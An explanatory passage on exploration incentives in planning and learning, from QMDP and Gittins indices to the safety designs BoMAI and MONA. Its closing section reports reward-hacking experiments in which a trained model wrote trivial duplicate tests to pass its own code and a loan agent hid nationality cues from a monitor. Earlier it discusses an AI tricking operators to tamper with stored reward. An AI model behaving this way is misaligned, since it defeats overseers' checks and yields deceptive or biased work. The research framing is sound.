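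### A planner that expects to find out anyway

Problems in which the agent cannot see the full state are hard to solve exactly. A complete planner for them, of the kind that Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) describe in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, makes no distinction between acting to change the world and acting to gain information. The same three researchers had already introduced a shortcut called QMDP in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (1995). It starts by computing Q(s, a), the value of action a in state s for an agent that can see the state. It then picks the action with the highest average value under the agent's beliefs:

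best action = the a that maximizes Σ b(s) Q(s, a)

Here b(s) is the probability that the state is s. The average accounts for uncertainty about the current state, but each Q(s, a) is calculated as if the agent will know the state exactly from the next step on. Under that assumption, the agent learns the state whatever it does, so an informative action gets no extra value for the information it provides.

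In the two-option example, QMDP assumes that it will know the better option from the second step onwards, whether or not it tries the new one. The later gains therefore cancel, and only the expected immediate rewards matter, which are 2p for the new option and 1 for the known one. QMDP tries the new option only if p is above 1/2, as would a planner that assumes it will learn nothing. With p = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, QMDP estimates a return of 21.9 from taking the known option, but the actual return is 20 because it repeats the mistake at every step.

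Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, writes that QMDP can be very effective in some domains but will not take informative actions. The claim about informative actions is slightly too strong, as the tiger problem shows. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and opening the other door gives a reward of 100. Listening gives a reward of −1 and reveals where the tiger is. Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, argue that QMDP would open a door at random. But by their formula, opening either door scores 50 and listening scores −1 + 100, or 99, so QMDP would listen. Listening scores well because it uses up one step for a small penalty, and QMDP assumes that all uncertainty will be gone after that step. If it could also wait with no penalty, waiting would score 100 and it would wait forever.

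A planner that expected its beliefs never to change would score listening at −1 + 50, or 49, and open a door immediately. Listening is instrumental exploration, but it is also the careful thing to do. Using certainty-equivalent planning to reduce exploration for the sake of safety therefore removes careful investigation along with reckless experiments.

QMDP goes wrong when looking carries a larger penalty than acting. Arora and colleagues describe a drone that starts in the middle of a three-by-three grid and searches for a car. Reaching the car's cell earns a reward of 100, any other move carries a penalty of 1, and climbing to see the whole grid carries a penalty of 2. Suppose the car is in one of the eight outer cells. QMDP's formula then gives 97.5 for climbing and 98 for setting off in any direction, because it assumes the car's position will be known after one move. The drone sets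 off without looking, and it can search at most six of the eight cells before a limit on the total penalty ends the flight.

### The cost of never probing

Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, worked out how the loss from never probing grows over time. In their system, the state x is a single number that the controller tries to keep near zero. At each step the controller takes an action u and observes C × u × x plus measurement noise of variance σ². The state then becomes Ax + Bu plus fresh random noise. The penalty grows with x² and u², so a large action is penalized heavily but gives a strong signal about x, while an action of zero produces an observation that is pure noise.

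They compared three controllers:

- The *open-loop* controller fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance and ignores every observation.
- The *certainty-equivalent* controller estimates x from its observations and multiplies the estimate by a number K, which gives the action that would be best if the estimate were exact.
- The *optimal* controller also allows for the effect of each action on later estimates.

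The certainty-equivalent controller can get stuck when its estimate is near zero. It then takes a small action and learns almost nothing, so the estimate stays near zero while random noise keeps moving the real state. If the estimate starts at exactly zero, this controller behaves like the open-loop one forever.

Whether the controller escapes depends on a quantity that measures the strength of its information:

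q = A²K²C²Σ̄² / σ²

Σ̄ is the variance of x when the controller learns nothing. A noisier sensor lowers q, and a controller that reacts more strongly to its estimate raises it. When the controller is nearly stuck, each step multiplies the expected square of its estimate by about D² + q, where D = A + BK is the factor by which x would shrink at each step if the controller could measure x exactly. If D² + q is below 1, the estimate shrinks towards zero and the controller's observations become useless.

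Maynard-Zhang and colleagues derived four thresholds for q. In their main simulation, A is 0.8 and the other coefficients are 1, which gives thresholds of about 0.08, 0.22, 0.89 and 3.45. The table gives each controller's total saving over T steps compared with open-loop control. A bounded saving stays below a fixed amount no matter how long the run is.

| q in the simulated system | Saving from optimal control | Saving from certainty-equivalent control |
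|---|---|---|
| Below 0.08 | Bounded | Bounded |
| 0.22 to 0.89 | Grows in proportion to T | Bounded |
| Above 3.45 | Grows in proportion to T | Grows in proportion to T |

The middle row is the main result. For intermediate q, certainty-equivalent control falls behind optimal control by an amount that grows in proportion to running time. The proofs don't settle how the optimal controller's saving behaves for q between 0.08 and 0.22, or how the certainty-equivalent controller's saving behaves for q between 0.89 and 3.45. In the simulation, the certainty-equivalent controller's saving began to grow with time only around q = 3.45.

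Finding the optimal controller can be intractable in systems like this one, as Maynard-Zhang and colleagues note, citing earlier work including Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), *Dual Control of Linear Systems from Bilinear Observations with Belief Space Model Predictive Control*. They therefore built a simpler controller, and the optimal one must save at least as much. The simpler controller follows the certainty-equivalent rule until its estimate is near zero and its uncertainty is near the maximum. Then, if it has not probed recently, it probes by adding a fixed push to its action. In the simulation, the push was 0.25, with at least five steps between probes.

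Probing is worthwhile here because, at q = 0.5, a single push of 0.25 from the stuck condition adds about 0.15 to the loss but yields information that reduces later loss by about 0.19. This system has no curiosity reward that could be removed to stop the probing.

The theorem does not give the extra loss per step from never probing, but the simulated system provides an upper limit. Over a long run of that system, a controller that learns nothing has an average loss of 2.78 per step and one that sees the state perfectly has an average loss of 1.37, so never probing can add at most 1.41 per step. The proofs cover only systems with a single state variable, although a simulation with three variables showed the same pattern.

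Bozkurt and colleagues give an upper bound for a much wider class of systems, provided that similar states lead to similar costs and similar next states. The loss from certainty-equivalent control is at most twice a sum over the remaining steps, whose terms grow with the expected error of the estimates. Certainty-equivalent control loses little if ordinary observations keep the estimates accurate whatever the agent does, but it loses a lot when the agent has to act specifically to learn something that matters. In the two-option example with p = 0.1, an agent that never tries the new option loses 9.1 over 100 steps and 99.1 over 1,000.

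### What the agent still learns

A certainty-equivalent agent still learns from what it observes. If it sees someone else try the new option and get 2, it switches to that option. It also tries any option that looks best under its current estimate. With p at 0.6, it expects 1.2 from the new option and takes it immediately. An agent whose estimates for unfamiliar actions start too high will try them one after another, because each looks best until poor results lower its estimate. Planning this way removes one motive for taking untested actions, so it offers little protection against an agent that is wrongly confident about them.

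Many standard reinforcement-learning algorithms are roughly certainty-equivalent, meaning that they act as though their present beliefs were fixed. Lidayan and colleagues include Q-learning in this group, along with policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards whatever has earned more reward. They think curiosity rewards are so popular because these rewards compensate for the value of information, which the algorithms leave out. A certainty-equivalent caterpillar, for instance, would need a bonus of more than 140 to set out for the bush.

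Deleting the curiosity reward therefore has its greatest effect on these agents. In the two-option example, they leave out the later gain, so the advantage of trying the new option is −(1−2p) + b. With p at 0.1 and a bonus b of 1, the agent tries the new option. Without the bonus it does not, whatever its discount factor. Some exploration may continue because of habits learned under the bonus or random actions added by the designer, but neither a bonus nor the prospect of a later gain now motivates the agent to seek information.

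### Memory can bring exploration back

A network trained by one of these algorithms may still explore if its policy can depend on what happened earlier. A policy without memory has to treat every step of the two-option example alike. Always taking the known option earns T and always taking the new one earns an average of 2pT, so training on reward favours the new option only if p is above 1/2.

If the policy can remember the result of one trial, it can try the new option first and keep it only if it gives a reward of 2. This is still a single fixed policy, but on average it earns p(T+1) − 1 more than always taking the known option. An algorithm that searches for the policy with the highest average reward over many such problems will favour it whenever that amount is positive. The algorithm does not need to represent beliefs or plan to learn anything, because the exploration is part of the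 policy it finds. Rentschler and Roberts's network, which had memory and explored after training on reward alone, is consistent with this account.

The memory can also be outside the network. If trying an option leaves a visible mark, or if the agent can write notes and read them later, a policy that responds only to its current observation can follow the same strategy.

One training method that avoids rewarding exploration, discussed by Arora and colleagues, is to have a network imitate a planner with access to the true state. The planner doesn't need to look for anything, so its demonstrations contain no searching for the network to copy. Later training on reward could still teach the network to explore if it had memory and encountered the same problem repeatedly.

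A designer can check in an explicit planner's code that beliefs stay fixed throughout each plan. This check isn't possible for a trained network, so the designer would have to test whether the network gives up immediate reward for information it could use later.

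## Discounting and shorter horizons in bandit problems

A certainty-equivalent planner leaves out the later gain from a discovery. Heavier discounting and a shorter horizon reduce that gain but keep it in the plan. The effect is easiest to measure in a *bandit*, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. An option doesn't change while the agent chooses others, so the agent can always return to it, and each choice changes only what the agent knows.

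Katehakis and Derman (1985), in *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials*, treat a clinical trial as a bandit problem in which each patient is one step and each treatment is an option with an unknown chance of success. A less proven treatment may be worse for the patient who gets it, but the result helps doctors choose for the next patient.

### The Gittins index

In 1974 Gittins and Jones published an exact solution for bandits with a constant discount factor. It gives each option a number, now called the Gittins index. Suppose the agent can play an uncertain option for as long as it likes and can switch at any time to a sure payment of λ per step. *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (Edwards, 2019) notes that the switch is permanent, because the payment never changes and the agent learns nothing more about the option it left. If λ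 is large the agent switches immediately, and if λ is small it plays the uncertain option first. The Gittins index is the λ at which these choices are equally good.

Edwards finds it by calculating how much better it is to play than to switch:

V(b) = the larger of m(b) − λ + γ × expected V(b′) and 0

Here m(b) is the expected payoff of the next play under belief b, and b′ is the belief after seeing the result. The index is the smallest λ for which V(b) is 0.

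The optimal policy is to choose the option with the highest index at every step. *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation* (Chakravorty and Mahajan, 2014) explains why this was a breakthrough. If there are ten options and each has 100 possible belief states, there are 100¹⁰ joint states, far too many for ordinary planning. The index can be computed for each option separately, so 1,000 index values are enough.

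In the two-option example, one trial settles everything, so the index has a simple formula. Trying the new option and then keeping whichever is better must be worth the same as taking λ forever:

2p + [2p + (1−p)λ] × γ/(1−γ) = λ/(1−γ), which gives λ = 2p / (1 − γ(1−p))

With p = 0.1, the new option's expected payoff is 0.2 per step. Its index is also 0.2 at γ = 0, but rises to 0.36 at γ = 0.5, 1.05 at γ = 0.9 and 1.83 at γ = 0.99. The agent tries the new option when its index exceeds 1, the known option's payoff. The gap between the index and the expected payoff works like a bonus for uncertainty, but it comes entirely from reward the agent expects to collect later, not from a curiosity reward.

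Most real options take more than one trial to judge. Katehakis and Derman consider a treatment that either succeeds, for a reward of 1, or fails, for a reward of 0. If every success rate is equally likely at the start, the expected payoff is 0.5, or 2/3 after one success, as in the earlier slot-machine example. If the agent tries the treatment once and then either commits to it or abandons it, a rough index λ for γ = 0.5 solves 0.5 − λ + 0.5 × (2/3 − λ) = 0, so λ is about 0.556. The exact index is slightly higher, at 0.559, because the agent can also keep testing after the first trial. The table shows exact indices from Katehakis and Derman, converted to payoffs per step.

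| Discount factor γ | Never tried (mean 0.5) | One failure (mean 0.333) | 4 successes, 4 failures (mean 0.5) | 19 successes, 19 failures (mean 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.559 | 0.376 | 0.516 | 0.504 |
| 0.75 | 0.621 | 0.426 | 0.536 | 0.510 |
| 0.9 | 0.703 | 0.500 | 0.568 | 0.520 |

For the untried treatment, the bonus falls from 0.203 at γ = 0.9 to 0.059 at γ = 0.5. *A Sampling-Based Method for Gittins Index Approximation* (2023) gives an index of 0.641 at γ = 0.8, which fits between the values in the table's last two rows. If a proven treatment works 60% of the time, an agent with γ = 0.75 tries the new one, but an agent with γ = 0.5 doesn't. At γ = 0.9, an agent values a treatment that failed its only trial as highly as one known to work half the time.

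Chakravorty and Mahajan cite a proof that the index never falls as γ rises, so lowering γ never makes an uncertain option look better against a sure one. But for an agent with a very long horizon, a modest reduction in γ achieves little. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) considers an agent whose beliefs about an option's average payoff follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. As γ approaches 1, the index approaches μ + zσ, where z is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction γ of the area to its left. By that approximation, cutting the effective horizon from 100,000 steps to 1,000 lowers the bonus zσ only from 4.26σ to 3.09σ.

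Even a patient agent eventually stops exploring if γ is below 1, because the expected benefit of further tests no longer justifies the reward it gives up to run them. Chakravorty and Mahajan describe results showing that an agent following the index settles on one treatment for good, with some chance that it isn't the best one.

### A hard cut-off and a gradual discount

A designer can shorten an agent's planning horizon by lowering γ or by setting a last step T. Katehakis and Derman point out that discounting at rate γ is equivalent to the experiment ending with probability 1−γ at each step. At γ = 0.9, the expected number of remaining steps stays at about 10 no matter how long the agent has been running, whereas with a fixed last step it falls to zero.

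With T steps left, the index of the new option in the two-option example is 2pT/(1 + p(T−1)). This equals the discounted index exactly when T = 1/(1−γ), so an agent with 10 steps left and an agent with γ = 0.9 both give the option an index of 1.05 and try it. If the option first appears five steps later, the discounting agent still gives it an index of 1.05 and tries it, but the other agent has only five steps left, so it gives the option an index of 0.71 and has no reason to try it. A cut-off therefore concentrates exploration near the start and guarantees a final step at which information has no value.

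The two methods also treat distant rewards differently. At γ = 0.9, discounting shrinks a reward 100 steps away by a factor of about 38,000, so a reward of 40,000 at that distance still counts for slightly more than 1. An agent with a cut-off of 10 steps ignores any reward that far away, whatever its size.

A cut-off makes optimal planning harder. Edwards notes that it requires a separate index for every number of steps remaining. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) studies the rule of choosing the option with the highest such index. With a cut-off, this rule is no longer guaranteed to be optimal when several options are uncertain.

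### Horizons and exploration in people

Psychologists can change a person's horizon by changing how many choices they have left. *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) describes one such experiment, the Horizon Task, in which 31 students each played 320 short games with two slot machines. The machines' average rewards differed by 4 to 30 points, and each machine's rewards varied around its average with a standard deviation of 8 points. The experimenters dictated the first four plays of each game. Players then had either one or six free choices, and could see from the start how many they would get.

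Wilson and colleagues used the dictated plays to separate two kinds of exploration. In some games, players had seen one machine three times and the other once. *Directed exploration* means favouring the less familiar machine because of what a play would reveal, and the researchers measured how much this preference grew when six choices remained. In other games, players had seen each machine twice, so neither offered more information. Choosing the worse-looking machine more often in those games was a sign of *random exploration*, which comes from noise in the decision. The researchers analysed only the first free choice, because people soon play the better machine more and so know more about it.

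Both kinds of exploration increased with the longer horizon. With six choices left, players still chose the less familiar machine half the time when its average so far was 8 points lower. Wilson and colleagues fitted a model that estimated each player's bonus for information, in points, and the noise in their choices. The bonus was higher with six choices than with one for 25 of 30 players, and the noise was higher for 28. On average the bonus was larger than optimal, and an optimal player would have had no noise.

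A curiosity reward that was the same for every new observation would favour the less familiar machine equally in games with one choice and games with six. The increase in this preference from one choice to six is therefore better evidence of instrumental exploration than the preference itself. Directed and random exploration seem to depend on different brain processes. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration*, magnetic stimulation of an area at the front of the brain reduced directed exploration when six choices remained but had no effect on random exploration.

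It is harder to establish whether people who discount steeply explore less. Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, gave 82 students the Horizon Task and 27 choices between money now and more money later, such as $11 today or $30 in a week. Steeper discounters showed less directed exploration (a correlation of −0.30), but discounting had no link with random exploration (0.04). In theory, discounting should affect exploration when six choices remain and make no difference when there is only one. The study found the opposite, with a correlation between discounting and choosing the less familiar machine of −0.01 at six choices and 0.35 at one. Steep discounters were about as likely as others to seek information when it was useful, but more willing to pick the uncertain machine when the information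 was useless, which Sadeghiyeh and colleagues suspect reflects a taste for risk.

The study is also a weak test of what lowering γ would do to a planner, because the time scales don't match. At the average discount rate in this sample, $30 tomorrow is worth about $29 today, and discounting that mild can hardly affect six choices made one after another in the same game.

People don't always explore less when exploring gives them no extra information. Nussenbaum and Daw (2024), in *Individual differences in strategic exploration may reflect rational consideration of learning*, had 163 adults pick apples from two trees, with one or four free choices. In half the blocks, players also saw the apple they would have got from the other tree. They would see the same information whichever tree they chose, so a longer horizon should have given them no extra reason to pick the less familiar one. They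 still picked it more often when they had four choices than when they had one. This may be partly because the players learned less from apples they had only seen than from apples they had picked. For someone who learns this way, giving up some reward to pick from the less familiar tree can be sensible.

*Beyond Rewards* (Dahmani, Amir and Gopnik, 2025) cites earlier research in which American children aged 3 to 8 chose uncertain options at strikingly high rates, even when told to seek rewards. In the paper's own studies, both children and adults took account of the value of information and the time horizon, so children's exploration is partly instrumental. It may not be entirely so, since Liquin and Gopnik found that children explored more than adults even though both groups predicted that exploring would be costly. Alternatively, children may act on a longer horizon than the experimenter's,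 since they have more time to benefit from what they discover (*Structure inference in complex environments improves from childhood to adulthood*, 2026).

A designer who lowers γ reduces directed exploration but not random exploration, because a lower γ reduces only the value of information. An agent that takes a random action on 5% of steps will do so at any discount factor. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* notes that well-tuned randomness can come close to optimal performance, so those actions can still be an effective way to explore.

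### High stakes

A low γ stops a trial only if the possible payoff is small enough. Suppose the untried option in the two-option example pays G per step with probability p, instead of 2, and otherwise pays nothing. The advantage of trying it is then:

(pG − 1) + p(G − 1) × γ/(1−γ)

This is positive when G > (1−γ)/p + γ. With p = 0.01 and γ = 0.5, the agent tries the option if a good result would give a reward of more than 50.5 per step. At γ = 0.95 the threshold is only 5.95, so steeper discounting rules out many trials, but no γ above 0 rules out all of them. Even at γ = 0 the agent tries the option if G is above 100, though the trial is then a gamble on the next reward, not exploration.

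The designer therefore has to know the largest payoff the agent might think possible before choosing γ. Deleting a curiosity reward doesn't require knowing this, because it sets b to zero whatever the payoffs are.

An example from Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, shows how strongly the best case affects what an agent investigates, even without discounting. An agent has an open box containing 10 and two closed boxes. The first contains 14 with probability 1/2, the second contains 18 with probability 1/5, and both are otherwise empty. Opening a box costs 1, and the agent can keep the contents of only one. A closed box's index is the value G at which the expected gain over G equals the cost of opening it:

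- For the first box, 1/2 × (14 − G) = 1, so G is 12.
- For the second box, 1/5 × (18 − G) = 1, so G is 13.

The optimal agent opens the second box first, although that box's contents are worth 3.6 on average and the first box's are worth 7. This order yields 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 for the reverse.

### Free and quickly useful information

If opening boxes cost nothing, the indices in Scully and Terenin's example would rise to 14 and 18, the largest amounts the boxes could contain. The agent would open any box that might hold more than the largest amount it had found so far.

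The same thing happens in the two-option example if the agent can take the known option on the first step and also see the reward the other would have given. It gives up nothing by looking, so the advantage is the later gain, pγ/(1−γ). With p = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, this is about 0.001, which is tiny but enough to settle the choice when nothing offsets it. With a hard cut-off, the advantage is p(T−1), which is positive whenever T is at least 2. The agent's reason to look disappears only at γ = 0 or T = 1, as in the myopic designs discussed in the next section.

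Discounting limits how much reward an agent will give up to look. With p = 0.1, the agent will give up as much as 1.9 at γ = 0.95 but only 0.1 at γ = 0.5. If the stakes are low, a designer could therefore combine steep discounting with a small penalty for each look to prevent looks that neither measure would prevent alone.

Discounting also has little effect on information that becomes useful almost immediately. If p is 0.4, trying the new option lowers the expected immediate reward by 0.2 and raises the expected reward on each later step by 0.4. The net expected gain is 0.2 for an agent with two steps left, and also for an agent with γ = 0.5. A certainty-equivalent planner would not try the option at any discount factor, since 0.4 is below its threshold of 1/2.

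In the tiger problem, listening first is worth −1 + 100γ, while opening a door at random is worth 50. The agent therefore listens if γ is above 0.51, and a steeper discount makes it open a door without knowing where the tiger is.

### The cost on tasks with delayed rewards

Discounting reduces the value of every later reward, including rewards that don't depend on exploration. Suppose an agent can either receive a reward of 1 per step or begin a project it fully understands, which yields nothing for 10 steps and then 10 per step forever. At γ = 0.95, the project is worth about 120 and the alternative 20. At γ = 0.5, the project is worth about 0.02 and the alternative 2, so the agent turns down the project.

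Some values of γ stop the unwanted trial without losing the project. In the two-option example with p = 0.1, the trial stops when γ is below about 0.89 and the project remains worthwhile when γ is above about 0.79, so a designer could choose 0.85. But if the project took 30 steps to start producing reward, it would need a γ above about 0.93, and no single value would meet both conditions. A hard cut-off fails even with the 10-step project, because the trial stops only when 9 or fewer steps remain, and the project produces no reward in that time. The drop in Rentschler and Roberts's Frozen Lake score without credit for later attempts was a loss of this kind.

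Steep discounting also makes an agent care less about lasting damage. Suppose an untested action gives a reward of 2 once, instead of the usual 1, but has a 30% chance of leaving the agent with nothing on every later step. Its expected advantage is 1 − 0.3γ/(1−γ), which is −4.7 at γ = 0.95 and 0.7 at γ = 0.5. The agent with γ = 0.5 therefore accepts a 30% chance of permanent ruin for one extra unit of reward, while the more patient agent refuses. This danger does not appear in ordinary bandits because the agent can always return to the options it left. Where mistakes can be permanent, lowering γ may stop an agent from running harmless tests while making it willing to risk ruin.

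## Ending the horizon at the episode or the step: BoMAI and MONA

Discounting weakens the incentive to investigate but removes it only at γ = 0. Counting rewards only up to a cut-off can remove it for particular discoveries, if the designer can ensure that those discoveries come too late to affect any counted reward. Two designs for safer AI use such a cut-off. BoMAI counts only the rewards of the current episode, and MONA trains each step of a task only on the reward for that step.

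### BoMAI's sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) as a highly capable system with no reason to seek power. The program runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads the text it prints on a screen, types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn zero. The next episode can start only when an operator is back inside and the door has locked. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe a glass room inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between them, a setup they think a nation or a large company could afford.

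Suppose BoMAI could find out whether a drug works by persuading the operator to run a trial outside. The operator has to leave the room to run it, which ends the episode. The computer records every reward for that episode before the trial produces a result. The result might help in later episodes, but BoMAI ignores their rewards when it chooses its actions. The same reasoning applies to gaining money or influence outside, which was the main concern of Cohen and colleagues.

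Information from inside the room can still be useful. If a task is ambiguous, asking the operator a question early in the episode may lead to a better answer later. In the two-option example, T becomes the length of an episode. With p = 0.1 and five-step episodes, a trial lowers the episode's expected total by 0.4, so even a Bayes-adaptive planner that counts only the current episode never makes the trial. If the same choice comes up in 200 consecutive episodes, that planner gives up an expected gain of 99.1. With ten-step episodes, it makes the trial on the first step.

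BoMAI has less reason to experiment than such a planner, because it plans each episode with its single most probable model of the world. If one model describes the untried option as good and another describes it as worthless, BoMAI ignores the option whenever the first model's probability p is below 1/2, however long the episode and however large the possible payoff. A certainty-equivalent planner that averaged over the models would take a 1% chance of 200 over a sure 1. But BoMAI also plans as though a hazard did not exist if its most probable model leaves the hazard out, even if its other models give a 40% chance of it.

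BoMAI can still have reason to ask questions when it plans with a single model, because that model can include uncertainty. If the model predicts that the operator is equally likely to want a short answer or a long one, for example, the best plan may be to ask. But BoMAI has no reason to test which of its models is right. It leaves that to a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes, more often when BoMAI expects to learn more from them.

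### What the proofs cover

The argument about the sealed room assumes that BoMAI's model of its situation is correct. But BoMAI learns this model from experience, and a false model can fit everything it has observed. Cohen and colleagues give the example of two models, one in which the reward is the number the operator gives and one in which it is the number stored in the computer's memory. The two agree as long as nothing has altered the memory. Under the second model, BoMAI might expect more reward from tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the memory. Learning about the outside world would then be useful to it.

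To discourage such models, Cohen and colleagues use a prior that penalises memory. Each model is a program that predicts BoMAI's observations and rewards. It can use unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ cells during one, and its prior probability includes a factor of β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. Because the room is sealed, an accurate model can treat the outside world as frozen during an episode and update it afterwards. A model in which outside events affect the current reward must also track those events, which should take more memory. If it needs 10 extra cells, it starts out about 1,000 times less probable at β = 0.5, and 10 billion times less probable at β = 0.1.

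A model is *benign* if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that the episode's own actions caused. Cohen and colleagues proved two main results:

- With probability 1, BoMAI's expected reward per episode eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, apart from a shortfall that shrinks to zero.
- As β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1.

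Both results require BoMAI's prior to give some probability to the true world and to the mentor's true policy. A prior that broad includes too many models for anyone to run BoMAI. The result about benign models also assumes that nobody tampers with the computer, and that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true model.

Cohen and colleagues offer preliminary evidence for the memory assumption. For each of ten simulated control tasks, they found the smallest neural network that scored above the median. The widest layer of that network had 8 to 24 units for the tasks with two to four state variables, and 400 and 1,600 units for the two tasks with 24 state variables. This is weak support, because these networks choose actions and don't need to model the world. A better test would compare the memory needed for one environment with the memory needed for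 the same environment plus something extra, but Cohen and colleagues found no existing data on that.

The proofs also don't establish how many episodes BoMAI needs before its models become benign. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument. They expect BoMAI to learn quickly from the mentor's episodes that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. A designer worried about dangerous investigations during that period would have to rely on this argument and on the room's walls.

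Indifference to the outside world also has a drawback, because BoMAI has no reason to avoid harming it. Cohen and colleagues consider whether BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. They think the operator could defeat such a threat by doing nothing after leaving the room, since BoMAI can affect the outside only through the operator.

### A test for which facts are worth knowing

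Cohen and colleagues support their argument with a *causal influence diagram*, a drawing of an agent's decision and rewards in which arrows run from causes to effects. An arrow from a fact to the decision means that the agent sees that fact before choosing. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) used these diagrams to determine when a fact can have value of information, meaning that seeing it before the decision would raise the highest expected reward the agent could achieve.

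Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, give the example of a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. Its reward is the person's fitness, which depends on the recommendation and on how active the person is. The program can't see the person's activity, but it sees a fitness tracker's step count and an estimate of walking distance, which the tracker calculates from the step count alone.

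For a problem with one decision, the test works as follows:

1. Rule out any fact that the decision itself affects, because the agent can't see it before deciding.
2. Find the rewards that the decision can affect.
3. Look for an open path between the fact and one of those rewards, following arrows in either direction. The decision and whatever else the agent already sees block any path through them, except where two arrows on the path point into the same node. That kind of junction is open only if the agent sees the node or one of its effects, or if the decision is one of its effects.

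Activity passes because it affects fitness directly, and the step count passes because a path leads from it back to activity and on to fitness. The distance estimate fails because its only path to fitness runs through the step count, which the program already has.

A fact that fails the test has no value under any probabilities and rewards, but passing shows only that it has value under at least some of them, and the agent may have no way to learn it. Activity, for example, passes even though the program can't measure it. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) make a related criticism of the 2019 definitions in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, arguing that they overstate an agent's incentives by including events the agent could never bring about.

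In the two-option example with T = 1, information about whether the untried option is good passes the test. With p = 0.1, knowing this in advance would raise the expected reward from 1 to 1.1, so the agent would give up as much as 0.1 in reward for a reliable hint. The result of a trial fails at the first stage because it is an effect of the only decision. A one-step agent can therefore benefit from information that arrives before it acts, but it has no reason to act in order to get information.

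When the horizon ends at the step, how much information-seeking remains depends on what the designer treats as a step. If one step covers a whole research task with dozens of searches, an early search can still improve the result the agent is rewarded for. If each search is a separate step, its usefulness to later steps doesn't count.

### Approval instead of foresight

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, reduces the horizon to a single step. This is meant to prevent multi-step *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want. The agent can still learn to do things that take many steps because an overseer, a person or another AI model, judges how useful each action will be later.

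Ordinary reinforcement learning also counts later rewards, but MONA favours the action a in state s that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. In practice, Farquhar and colleagues cut each recorded run into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward if it isn't already included, and train the network in the usual way.

The MONA paper also proves a theorem about what the agent has an incentive to control. In a causal influence diagram, an agent can have an incentive to control something only if arrows lead from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is optimizing. Every later state and reward meets this condition under ordinary reinforcement learning, but only the immediate reward, the approval and the next state meet it under MONA.

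The theorem is about control, but the same reasoning applies to exploration if the state includes everything the agent has observed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an experiment produces a result, the result allows a better-informed action, and that action leads to a later reward. Under MONA, the training signal for the earlier step doesn't include the later reward, so the experiment gets no credit for it. The signal does include the overseer's approval, so the agent has an incentive to make an experiment look useful to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA leaves this kind of manipulation possible.

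In the two-option example, let A be the extra approval that the overseer gives for trying the new option. The advantage of trying is then

−(1−2p) + A.

With p = 0.1, the agent learns to try the option only if A is above 0.8. An overseer who correctly calculated the later gain at γ = 0.95 would set A at 1.9, and the agent would explore as a far-sighted planner does. Farquhar and colleagues proved more generally that MONA produces the best policy if approval equals the true future value of each action under that policy. But if the overseer scored each action by how well their own policy would do afterwards, and that policy always took the known option, a trial would earn no extra approval, whatever it might reveal.

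Approval takes the place of the curiosity bonus b in the formula, but the overseer can withhold it from experiments that seem useless or dangerous. An experiment that brings reward only later is reinforced only if the overseer's approval makes up for the immediate reward it loses. Removing a curiosity reward does not give the overseer this control over instrumental exploration.

The drawback is that the agent won't learn to run valuable experiments that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues compare these to "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a blunder. An overseer would not have approved of it in advance, so MONA would be unlikely to teach it. They think this drawback outweighs the benefits for present systems, whose mistakes do limited damage, and recommend MONA only for much more capable systems or for settings where even rare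 hidden failures would be unacceptable.

### Three experiments on reward hacking

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent received less reward during training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The pattern held across ten runs of each method.

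The second setting was a simulated loan office. The model summarised an application, then decided whether to accept it based only on that summary. The researchers designed the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

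The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to write more negative summaries for English applicants, who were always rejected in the rigged data, than for Welsh ones. When the researchers switched only the nationality on an application, the agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and switching nationalities did not affect its score.

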